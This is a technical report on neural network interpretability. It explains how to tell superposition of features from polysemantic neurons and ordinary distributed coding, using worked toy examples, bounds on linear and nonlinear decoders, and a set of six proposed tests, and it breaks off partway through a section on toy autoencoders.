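# How to Tell Superposition from Ordinary Distributed Coding in Neural Networks

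## Polysemantic neurons, distributed codes and superposition

In artificial neural networks, superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog in a picture or the fact that a sentence is in French. Superposition can work if the features' directions in the layer's activation space overlap only a little and few features are present at once. Interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal activity to work out what it computes, adopted the idea to explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. For example, some neurons in vision networks fire on both poetry and dice.

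The explanation affects how a researcher can separate the features. If a layer holds fewer features than neurons, but they don't line up with the neurons, a change of coordinates can separate them. If the features outnumber the neurons, the researcher has to search for more directions than there are neurons, which no change of coordinates can provide. A neuron that fires on poetry and dice could occur in either case. It could also occur in several of the "distributed" codes that psychologists and neuroscientists had described long before, in which many neurons together represent each thing.

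### Activations, features and directions

A layer of width m has m neurons and turns each input into m numbers, called activations. These form a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

A feature is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the standard reference on the subject, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, only properties that people understand, would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might discover before any chemist had described it. They tentatively chose the third, properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. This report uses a looser definition, in which a feature is a property that has a value on each input and that someone claims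 the network represents. The definition includes the claim because the number of features in a layer depends on which properties one lists to begin with.

Most work on superposition assumes that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the layer adds these directions up:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the activation vector, f₁ is the value of feature 1 on the present input, w₁ is its feature direction, and d is the number of features. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen", as if the space had one direction for royalty and another for gender. The activations have to be linear in the features, but the features can be very complicated functions of the input.

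A decoder is a map that recovers feature values from h. The simplest decoder takes the dot product of h with a feature's direction. With two features and directions of length one, decoding feature 1 this way gives f₁ + (w₁·w₂)f₂. The second term is interference from feature 2, and it disappears when the directions are orthogonal, because w₁·w₂ is then zero. Interference causes little error when features are sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, because a feature adds no interference when its value is zero.

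In some layers, the neuron axes have no special role. For example, you can multiply every word embedding in a network by an invertible matrix M and put the inverse of M into the weights that come next. All the coordinates change, but the network still computes the same thing. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues say that such layers have no privileged basis.

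An activation function can make a layer's axes meaningful. The ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, separately on each axis. Applied to the vector (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). But if the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on where the axes are, training is somewhat more likely to line features up with them. This applies to the neurons of convolutional vision networks and of the MLP layers in transformers, which apply an activation function to each unit. It may also apply to brains, if a neuron uses energy to fire. Asking whether a neuron is polysemantic makes sense only in layers like these, but superposition can also occur in layers without such an activation function.

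### Thorpe's coloured shapes

The difference between distributed codes and superposition is easiest to see in an example that Simon Thorpe published in 1989 and Olah (2023) reworked in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*. In the example, neurons that are either on or off represent sixteen possible objects, each combining one of four colours with one of four shapes. Thorpe described four codes for the objects and named them as if they lay on a line from local to distributed, but Olah thinks that two separate things vary between them.

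The local code has sixteen neurons, one for red circles, one for red squares and so on. It can do two things that the codes with fewer neurons can't. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without confusion, and a neuron in the next layer can use a weighted sum and a threshold to select any group of objects, for instance black circles and white triangles but neither black triangles nor white circles. Olah also warns about linear probes, which are linear decoders trained on labelled examples to predict a named property. A probe for "red" would succeed perfectly on this layer by adding up the four red neurons, although nothing in the layer represents red as a single feature.

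Thorpe's semi-local code has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and a green square turns on "green" and "square". This is composition, which means representing an item by combining independent features, and it is what many people in machine learning mean by a distributed representation. It helps generalisation because whatever later layers learn about green from squares carries over to circles. However, a red circle and a blue square shown together turn on the same four neurons as a red square and a blue circle. A single neuron in the next layer also cannot select black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. The sums "black + circle" and "white + triangle" would each have to exceed the threshold while "black + triangle" and "white + circle" stayed at or below it, but both pairs of sums contain the same four weights and therefore have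 the same total.

The highly distributed code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, one per object. Each neuron fires for eight of the sixteen objects and has no interpretable meaning on its own. As in the local code, the features are colour-shape pairs, and there are four times as many features as neurons. Olah calls this maximal superposition. A later neuron can still pick out any one object, because each pattern is a corner of a four-dimensional cube and a flat cut can separate one corner from the rest. But if objects are assigned to corners arbitrarily, the neuron generally can't pick out all the red objects.

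That leaves the semi-distributed code, in which green might be neurons A and B together and square might be D and E. For an illustration with round numbers (these are not Thorpe's own), let three neurons carry colour:

- green turns on A and B
- red turns on B and C
- blue turns on A and C
- white turns on all three

Three more neurons encode shape in the same way, so sixteen objects now need six neurons. Each object is still a combination of a colour and a shape, but the patterns for different colours overlap, as do those for different shapes. The drawback is that a green object and a red object appearing together turn on A, B and C, which is the pattern for white.

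| Code | Neurons | Features | Composition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 16 colour-shape pairs | no | no |
| Semi-local | 8 | 4 colours and 4 shapes | yes | no |
| Semi-distributed | 6 in the illustration | 4 colours and 4 shapes | yes | yes |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 16 colour-shape pairs | no | yes |

Composition and superposition trade off against each other because a layer has a limited number of activation patterns. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, each of the 2^n combinations needs its own pattern, so n cannot exceed m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so up to 2^m features fit, but telling them apart then takes a nonlinear decoder. On Olah's account, distributed representations therefore trade good generalisation against room for more features than neurons, although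 people sometimes credit them with both.

A layer can represent some combinations of features without needing a neuron for each feature, because real features rarely occur in every combination. With a thousand features, a layer needs a thousand on-off neurons if any subset can be present, but only ten if exactly one is present at a time. If at most two are present, there are 500,501 possible combinations, and nineteen neurons have enough patterns for them. So when features are sparse, allowing a few to occur together requires few extra neurons. This count shows that enough patterns exist, but not that a simple decoder could read them. Olah addresses decoding by appealing to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies when one can recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.

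### Rotation by 45 degrees

Mixed responses are not enough to identify superposition, even though every superposed code in Thorpe's set has neurons with mixed responses. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a very small example to separate the two ideas.

Start with two features and two neurons, one feature on each. The directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both neurons are as clean as anyone could wish. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. They become (1/√2, 1/√2) and (−1/√2, 1/√2), and the two neurons carry

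neuron 1 = (f₁ − f₂)/√2  and  neuron 2 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both features. If feature 1 is "poetry" and feature 2 is "dice", a researcher who looked at the neurons one at a time would find only two polysemantic neurons. Yet the dot product of the directions is still zero, so both features can be recovered exactly. The sum of the two activations, divided by √2, gives f₁, and neuron 2 minus neuron 1, divided by √2, gives f₂. With f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1, the activations are about 1.41 and 2.83, and decoding them gives 3 and 1. This works however often the two features occur together, so it doesn't depend on sparsity.

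The same is true in four dimensions. The directions ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1) are mutually orthogonal, and every neuron takes part in every feature with equal strength. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that a code can be as distributed as possible, with extremely polysemantic neurons, and still have no more features than dimensions.

If five features are represented by directions spaced evenly in a plane, like the points of a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31 and the others about −0.81. Rotating the plane changes what each neuron responds to, but it preserves the angles between the features and therefore their dot products. A researcher therefore can't remove the overlap by choosing different axes.

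### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Rotation is one of several ways neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Chan's post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three.

One is the case just described, in which the features are orthogonal but lie off the neuron axes. This needs explaining in a layer with an activation function, which encourages training to align features with neurons. Chan suggests that training may stop at a messy but adequate solution. This is more likely when features are sparse, because two features that seldom occur together seldom cause an error by sharing a neuron. In some experiments, networks do become polysemantic even with neurons to spare. Chan also suggests that two features may be correlated in the data, so that one neuron for a blend of them does almost as well as two, but doubts that this explains the blatant cases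 in language models, where a neuron responds to things that look completely unrelated.

Neurons may also mix variables because the computation requires it. Chan trained a network of four ReLU neurons to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural method uses the identity xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], with the neurons approximating each square with straight line segments. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both and might suspect superposition, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the layer has four neurons. One could reply that x + y and x − y are the real features and that the researcher tested for the wrong ones, a view with which Chan has some sympathy.

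Features may also not be directions. If a direction stood for a concept and length along it for intensity, scaling up a layer's activations should make the network more confident of the same answer. Chan cites an experiment from the research company Conjecture in which scaling one layer of the vision network InceptionV1 changed the label of a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because InceptionV1 normalises its activations with fixed constants, and the result may not carry over to modern transformers. Chan also thinks that most of what networks represent is probably linear, because linear probes work well and researchers can steer a model effectively by adding a direction to its activations.

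Chan calls the remaining route compositional representation without features, though it is unrelated to composition in Olah's sense. To prove how much a network of a given size can memorise, theorists construct weights that extract individual bits of a number and use them to look up stored answers. The neurons in such a network carry bits. The constructions need weights too extreme for ordinary computer arithmetic, so training is unlikely to find them. Chan still thinks a network that memorises a lot of evenly spread data might end up with something similar, a dense binary code.

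But Thorpe's four-neuron example is a dense binary code. Olah classifies it as maximal superposition, and Chan classifies it as polysemanticity without superposition. Olah counts each of the sixteen objects as a feature, which gives sixteen features on four neurons. Chan sees no reasonable list of features there, unless one is willing to count every combination of bits. Someone who counted the bits themselves as features would get four features on four neurons, with no overlap. The activations are identical in all three accounts, so whether the code is superposition depends entirely on what counts as a feature. According to Chan, Jake Mendel commented on a draft that no existing technique could cleanly distinguish such a code from the other causes of polysemanticity.

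It is still unclear how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from superposition. Chan had no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and guessed that superposition causes a substantial fraction of what people observe. Shi and colleagues reported in 2026 that nobody had measured how much each competing explanation contributes in a trained model.

### Which implies which

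Overlap forces polysemanticity, meaning that some neuron must respond to more than one feature. The dot product of two directions is a sum over neurons, and each term multiplies the two directions' entries for that neuron. If the sum is not zero, at least one neuron has a nonzero entry in both directions and so responds to both features. Once d exceeds m, some pair has to overlap, because a space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions. A diagram in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, is captioned "Superposition implies polysemanticity", and Chan quotes the same implication from a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda.

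The implication is weak, because it holds even if features share only one neuron and every other neuron in the layer responds to a single feature. The features that share the neuron may also be closely related, such as dogs and wolves, in which case few people would call the neuron polysemantic.

The converse does not hold, as the rotation showed and as Nanda warns in the glossary. Finding a feature direction also does not show that a layer uses superposition. A successful probe or steering experiment supports the claim that some feature is linear, but a layer can hold up to m linear features with no overlap.

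Distributed codes are more loosely related to both ideas, partly because the word "distributed" has no agreed meaning. Course slides from the University of Toronto define it as a many-to-many relation in which many neurons represent each concept and each neuron helps to represent many concepts. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* considers only the number of stimuli per neuron, so a network with fifty copies of a "red circle" neuron is still local. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, objects to both tests. In a classic model of reading, each letter unit takes part in many words and each word involves many letter units, yet a unit that stands for the letter T has a meaning by itself. Roy's only test is whether one can interpret a unit without looking at the others. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, argues that "local" and "distributed"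 describe neural codes poorly and that the field needs a better taxonomy.

In the broadest usage, which is the most convenient here, a code is distributed if it represents each item by a pattern over many neurons. Such a code need not involve polysemantic neurons or superposition. Thorpe's semi-local code, for example, spreads every object over two neurons, but the neuron for green responds only to green. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. This is nearly right, but a layer whose activations can be negative is an exception. It can represent one feature with a neuron's positive activations and another with its negative ones, so m neurons can hold 2m features even though each feature uses only one neuron.

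### Other meanings of superposition

The term "superposition" has an older use in this literature. Tim van Gelder's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), argued that the common feature of all the codes people call distributed is that they are superposed, with "multiple contents represented over the same space". LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter that follows van Gelder's later work, lists the weaker senses of "distributed" that he found inadequate. A representation may be merely extended, using many units for each item. Or it may be a coarse code, in which broadly tuned units overlap and the network gains precision by pooling them. Van Gelder's stronger sense requires superposition, in which the same resources represent more than one content.

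This is sharing, which comes in degrees and doesn't require more contents than units. The textbook's example is the Hopfield network, a model of memory that stores patterns in one shared set of weights and can hold about 0.18 memories per unit, or about 180 for a thousand units. The chapter also counts it as superposition when several concepts draw on the same elementary features. Olah calls something very close to this composition, and distinguishes it from superposition. Van Gelder grew less sure of the approach, and his later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, grants that defining distribution by how items correspond to resources "may be misguided".

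In quantum mechanics, a system is in superposition when its state does not align with any of the observable states. Jason Gross pointed out to Chan that this is closer to polysemanticity. Some recent interpretability work uses an even looser definition. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines concepts as being in superposition when their representations sum to the representation of the whole input, regardless of how many concepts there are or whether they overlap.

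The small examples show how much these meanings differ. Two features on two separate neurons are in superposition only by Modell's definition, since their contributions add. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, they also meet the physicist's definition and van Gelder's, the latter because both contents now occupy both neurons. They still don't meet the definition of Elhage and colleagues, which requires more features than dimensions. Of the examples, only the five directions in a plane meet it. So a paper can correctly report "features in superposition" in Modell's sense without giving any evidence of superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense.

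From here on, superposition means that features have overlapping directions and a decoder can still recover their values to a stated accuracy. In the strong sense, there are also more such features than dimensions. The weaker sense is easy to satisfy. For example, two directions 60 degrees apart in a plane overlap, yet solving two linear equations recovers both values exactly, without sparsity or a nonlinear decoder. Elhage and colleagues would not call that superposition. Most claims about superposition in trained networks use the strong sense, so evidence of overlap alone isn't enough to establish them.

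## What each kind of code predicts, and six tests

Whether a layer uses superposition depends on which features it is supposed to hold, which of them occur together, and how someone would read them back. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the two-part definition adopted above a precise form that makes all three explicit.

They write the sum of feature directions as h = Wf, where the columns of the matrix W are the d directions and f is the list of feature values. A decoder's score on feature i is the share of the feature's variance that it explains:

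R²ᵢ = 1 − (average squared error on fᵢ) / (variance of fᵢ)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average. A set of features is in superposition, up to a tolerance ε, if it meets two conditions:

1. Each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. A single decoder reads every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε.

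The first condition excludes the orthogonal code rotated by 45 degrees, no matter how polysemantic its neurons are. The second excludes directions that overlap too much for the values to be recovered. Requiring a "single" decoder effectively means that the decoders for all the features must work on the same distribution of inputs, since separate decoders can be stacked into one. This matters because researchers often train each probe on its own labelled dataset, in which few of the other features may vary.

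The second condition also depends on which inputs occur. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in a plane. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. Dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, gives the vector (1/3, 0). Salmon, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, gives the same vector, so no decoder can tell the two apart. But if no input contains more than two of the three colours, each vector corresponds to only one combination of red, green and blue.

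Elhage and colleagues used a purely geometric criterion, under which a linear representation exhibits superposition if WᵀW, the matrix of dot products between all pairs of directions, is not invertible. This happens whenever one direction is a linear combination of the others, which is unavoidable once d exceeds m. The colour code meets the criterion even on inputs where salmon and dark red are indistinguishable, because the criterion depends only on the directions, not on whether the values can be recovered.

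Shi and colleagues turned the two-part definition into a quantity called the packing degree. For a given tolerance and class of decoders, it is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions, divided by the width. A packing degree above 1 is superposition in the strong sense. An orthogonal code has a packing degree of 0 because its features don't overlap.

Thorpe's four-neuron code shows how much the packing degree depends on the feature list. If the features are the sixteen objects, shown one at a time, fifteen of them meet both conditions, and the packing degree is 15/4, or 3.75. The sixteenth turns on no neurons, so its direction is zero and overlaps nothing. If the features are the four bits instead, their directions are the neuron axes and the packing degree is 0. The definition therefore can't settle the disagreement between Olah and Chan.

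### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition, which Shi and colleagues work through, has one neuron and two features. The features are independent, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The neuron adds the first and subtracts the second, so h = f₁ − f₂. The features' directions are +1 and −1, so their dot product is −1.

The decoder returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second:

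| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Decoder's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 and 0 (wrong) |

The decoder makes a mistake only when both features are active, which has probability p². Each feature's average squared error is therefore p². Its variance is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

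This is about 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. One neuron can represent both features as accurately as desired if they are rare enough.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. The best one has an R² equal to the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so

R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2.

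Making the features rarer doesn't help here, because the variance of f₁ shrinks at the same rate as the interference from f₂. For rare features and a tolerance below one half, the packing degree is 2 with the ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one.

Sharing the neuron is worthwhile only when the features are sparse. If the whole neuron is instead given to f₁ and the guess for f₂ is always its average, the total squared error is p(1 − p). The shared code's total is 2p², which is smaller only if p is below 1/3.

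A researcher who doesn't know the code might fit a linear regression for f₁ and get an R² of 0.5, but at p = 0.01 the ReLU decoder recovers 99% of the feature's variance from the same neuron. So a low linear score doesn't show that a feature is absent or only faintly encoded.

Many probes are classifiers rather than regressions, and a classifier would do much better here. The rule "f₁ is present if h exceeds 1/2" uses a threshold to do the same job as the ReLU, and it is wrong only when both features are active.

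Classifiers can also fail on features that the activations do contain. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, simulated superposed features and withheld certain combinations from training. For example, if feature 1 appeared only with feature 2 in training, a probe might learn to rely partly on feature 2 and then fail when feature 1 appears with feature 3. With up to 500 features, linear probes were right about 83% of the time on new combinations, while a sparse coding method that learned the directions itself reached 92%. The same kind of method reached about 97% when given the true directions, and it held up at every size they tried, up to 10,000 features, so the information the probes missed was in the activations.

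### How much overlap is unavoidable

A short argument gives the smallest total overlap that is possible once d exceeds m. Suppose all d directions have length one.

The diagonal entries of WᵀW are then all 1, so they add up to d. This total is also the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, of which at most m are nonzero. The sum of squares of m numbers that add up to d is smallest when they are all equal to d/m, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least m(d/m)² = d²/m. For a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues have the same total as the squared entries. The diagonal accounts for d of it, and the rest is the overlap between different features:

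Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m, summed over all i ≠ j.

For five features in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The pentagon meets it exactly, because each feature's squared dot products add up to 1.5.

There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). At least one pair must have an overlap of magnitude at least the square root of this value, which mathematicians call the Welch–Rankin bound. The three colours meet this bound exactly, since every pair has a dot product of −1/2.

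The bound rises very slowly as features are added. In a layer of width 1,000, the typical overlap is at least 0.022 for 2,000 features and 0.032 for a million, and the bound stays below 1/√1000, or about 0.032, however many features are added. Random directions also have a typical overlap of about 1/√m, so finding a huge number of nearly orthogonal directions in a layer is weak evidence that they are features.

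### The limit on linear decoders

More generally, if features are uncorrelated, the R² values that linear decoders can achieve on them add up to at most m.

To see why, rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, which changes none of the best R² values. Uncorrelated features then behave like perpendicular vectors of length one, with correlation playing the part of the cosine. The layer's m activations are combinations of these vectors, so they span a space of at most m dimensions. The best linear estimate of a feature is its projection onto that space, and its R² is the squared length of the projection. For a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the squared lengths of the projections onto a space add up to the dimension of the space. So

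R²₁ + R²₂ + … + R²_d ≤ m.

In the one-neuron example, the two R² scores of 1/2 add up to 1. With ten times as many features as neurons, linear decoders can average an R² of at most 0.1. At most m/0.9 features can reach an R² of 0.9, so the packing degree for linear decoders at that accuracy can't exceed about 1.11.

The rule fails when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues show that if the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less, a linear decoder can recover every feature exactly, however many there are. For example, if a third feature always equals the sum of two others, two dimensions can hold all three. Something close to this happens in text, where "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Interference from correlated features can then reinforce the correct reading instead of corrupting it. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. It meets their definition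 of superposition, but it shows that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions because the features are redundant.

### How one linear map can read a million features

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved a result that seems to contradict this limit. They distinguish linear representation, in which the activations are a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a linear decoder can read the values back. They showed that a layer width of order k² log d is enough for one fixed linear map to read all d features to within an error ε, on every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width.

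The two results are compatible because they use different measures of error. Garg and colleagues bound the absolute error, while R² measures error relative to the feature's variance, which is tiny if the feature is rare.

Suppose a layer has 2,000 neurons and a million features with random directions, and that ten features chosen at random are active on each input, each with a value of 1. The dot product of the layer's activations with a feature's direction gives the feature's value plus interference, whose typical size is √(10/2000), or about 0.07. The result is about 1 for features that are present and about 0 for absent ones, so a threshold at 1/2 classifies almost all of them correctly. Without the threshold, however, this decoder has a far worse R² than one that always outputs zero. Each feature is present on only one input in 100,000, so its variance is about 0.00001, while the variance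 of the error is about 0.005, which is 500 times as large. Even the best linear decoder can average an R² of only about 0.002.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derived a formula for typical inputs like these. With random directions and no other noise, a width of

(2k/ε²) · ln(2d/δ)

is enough to keep all d readings within ε of the truth, except with probability δ. For the layer just described, with ε = 0.5, the chance of any error that large among the million readings is below 3 in 100,000.

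The width in Vompa's formula grows in proportion to k, whereas the width Garg and colleagues require grows roughly as k². Their guarantee must cover every allowed input, including those on which all the active features push one reading in the same direction. Overlaps of about 1/√m then add up to k/√m, whereas on typical inputs they partly cancel and total only √(k/m). Garg and colleagues also proved that any linear map needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) · log(d/k), so a better choice of directions can't avoid the near-quadratic growth.

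Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same gap for a decoder that uses a bias and a ReLU to identify which on-off features are active. It can succeed on almost all inputs with up to order m/log d active features, but it can succeed on every input only up to about √m active features. One of their examples has fifty features in 25 dimensions, where every pair of directions has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. With k features active, an absent feature can have a readout as high as k/7, and a present one can have a readout as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. A threshold is therefore guaranteed to separate them only up to k = 3, but the paper also gives an input with six active features that a suitable threshold decodes correctly.

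Garg and colleagues proved that the ReLU doesn't remove the near-quadratic requirement in the worst case either. It improved R² in the one-neuron example by setting interference on an absent feature to zero. But a ReLU applied to one weighted sum can distinguish a present feature from an absent one only when a threshold on the same sum could.

### Decoders that search

A different kind of decoder solves an optimisation problem for each input. The best-known method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h. This favours lists with few active features. For suitable directions, including random ones, basis pursuit exactly recovers every input with k active features when the width is of order k log(d/k).

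In the three-colour example, searching recovers a colour that dot products miss. Full red with a quarter of green gives the vector (0.875, 0.217). Its dot product with green's direction is −0.25, so a decoder that takes dot products and applies a ReLU outputs zero for green. A search that allows at most two colours, in nonnegative amounts, finds 1 for red and 0.25 for green, because the vector lies between the red and green directions and no other pair can produce it.

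For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery requires a width of about 920 and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer width of 4,096 lies between the two. These estimates are rough because they set the unknown constants in both formulas to one. In the group's simulations, recovery began at about twice the width given by the nonlinear formula, which would be about 1,840 here. For linear recovery, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 15,300 on typical inputs, with ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. That width is sufficient but may not be necessary. A width of 4,096 also lies between these more careful figures.

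A layer of that width could therefore hold features that a search can decode but a linear map can't. It is less clear how the network would use them, because its next layer starts by taking weighted sums. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out an iterative search over several layers, but that shows only that suitable weights exist. So a claim of superposition should specify a decoder, ideally one that the network could implement itself.

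### The six tests

The definition and the bounds suggest six tests of a claim that a layer uses superposition. The tests combine conditions from the sources above and are not a published checklist.

1. Independent feature list: the features come from a list that someone drew up without counting directions found in the layer, and they can vary separately. This rules out treating the size of a sparse dictionary as a number of features, and it rules out redundant features.
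2. Overlap: the feature directions have nonzero dot products, by more than the error in estimating them. This rules out orthogonal codes, rotated or not.
3. Joint recovery: one decoder reads all the features to a stated accuracy on the same inputs, including combinations it was not trained on. This rules out directions that overlap so much that different inputs collide.
4. Count above width: the features that pass the first three tests outnumber the layer's dimensions. This rules out cases of mere overlap, such as two directions 60 degrees apart in a plane.
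5. Predicted dependence on sparsity and width: errors grow when more features are active at once, and the overlap shrinks as the layer gets wider. This rules out polysemantic neurons that arise for other reasons and persist when there are neurons to spare.
6. Use by the network: changing a feature's value in the layer changes the later computation in the way the claim predicts. This rules out information that only the researcher's decoder reads.

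Passing the first four tests establishes superposition in the strong sense. The fifth tests whether the layer shares dimensions because it has too few, in which case it should stop sharing them when it has plenty. The sixth tests whether the network uses the features.

The first test is the hardest to pass in a trained network, because nobody has a complete list of its features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the list can, in principle, be recovered from the activations. Suppose every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from some dictionary, different sparse sums are never nearly equal, and the features occur in rich enough combinations. Then no other such dictionary can describe the same activations with fewer active features per input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active features on some inputs.

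They explain the idea with the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space when the two appear together, but describing a tree alone takes a second word meaning "no sidewalk". This creates pressure to have separate words for trees and sidewalks.

The paper also compares sparse dictionaries of different sizes trained on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary up to 131,072. This is encouraging, but the theorem assumes that an exact sparse dictionary exists, which is much of what is in doubt. The theorem also doesn't settle the dispute over Thorpe's four-neuron code. A dictionary of four bits is smaller than one of sixteen objects, but it uses up to four items at a time instead of one, so the theorem doesn't exclude the four-bit dictionary.

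The second test is easy to get wrong, because the direction that adds a feature to the activations can differ from the direction that reads it. For the two feature directions 60 degrees apart, a probe that reads one feature without interference has to be perpendicular to the other feature's direction. The two probes are therefore 120 degrees apart, and their dot product is negative even though the features' dot product is positive. Garg and colleagues construct codes in which a feature's own direction and its probe are almost perpendicular. Researchers therefore can't measure the overlap between features by comparing the weights of trained probes. They can estimate the feature directions by regressing the activations on the feature values, while the reverse regression gives the probes.

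For the sixth test, Shi and colleagues offer a useful scale of claims about a feature. The lowest claim is that the layer encodes the feature at all. The next are that a given class of decoders can read it and that its direction has been identified. The higher levels require interventions or successful predictions about what the network will do. Decoding alone is weak evidence that the network uses a feature. The survey cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable untrained random networks make the AND of every pair of input features readable.

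### What each code predicts

The table compares the codes on commonly reported observations. "Compositional" means a code like Thorpe's semi-local one, and "superposed" means superposition in the strong sense. The last column shows whether each observation distinguishes superposition from the other three codes.

| Observation | Local | Rotated orthogonal | Compositional | Superposed | Discriminates? |
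|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron responds to unrelated features | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| One item activates many neurons | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A linear probe finds a named property | yes | yes | yes | often | no |
| Adding a direction steers the output | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The layer distinguishes more items than it has neurons | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Two items shown together get confused | no | sometimes | yes | sometimes | no |
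| Feature directions overlap | no | no | no | yes | yes, but only for the weak sense |
| A nonlinear decoder clearly beats the best linear one | no | no | no | yes, if the features are uncorrelated | partly |
| Errors on one feature grow with the number of others active | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| One decoder recovers more separately varying features than there are neurons | no | no | no | yes | yes |

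Testing whether a nonlinear decoder outperforms a linear one only partly distinguishes superposition from ordinary distributed coding, because a nonlinear decoder also does better on properties that the layer doesn't represent linearly. For example, no directions overlap in the semi-local code, yet a nonlinear decoder can select Thorpe's black circles and white triangles, while a weighted sum and a threshold can't.

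Confusion between items can also look like interference. The semi-local code confuses some pairs of objects but still represents every colour and shape without error, so researchers testing for interference have to measure errors on features rather than items.

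## Toy networks whose features are known

Nobody knows the true list of a language model's features, so researchers can't check a claimed list against it. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves and training small networks to pass them through a narrow layer. In such a network, a researcher can inspect every feature direction, every overlap between directions and every error in reading a feature back out.

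### A small autoencoder

The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. The input is the list f of d feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the rest. The network computes

h = Wf  and  f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h has only m entries, fewer than d, and b holds a constant for each feature, its bias. The design is "tied" because the same matrix writes and reads, so wᵢ is both the direction that adds feature i and the direction that reads it. Training minimises the average of

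Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. Elhage and colleagues used 20 features in 5 dimensions, with importance 0.7ⁱ, and 80 features in 20 dimensions, with importance 0.9ⁱ. The results looked much the same at both sizes.

Their introductory example has five features in two dimensions. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is zero on 80% of inputs, the network stores the four most important as two antipodal pairs (pairs of opposite directions) and drops the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks kept only the m most important features at every level of sparsity.

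### Why the ReLU matters

For the linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis to show that training in effect minimises

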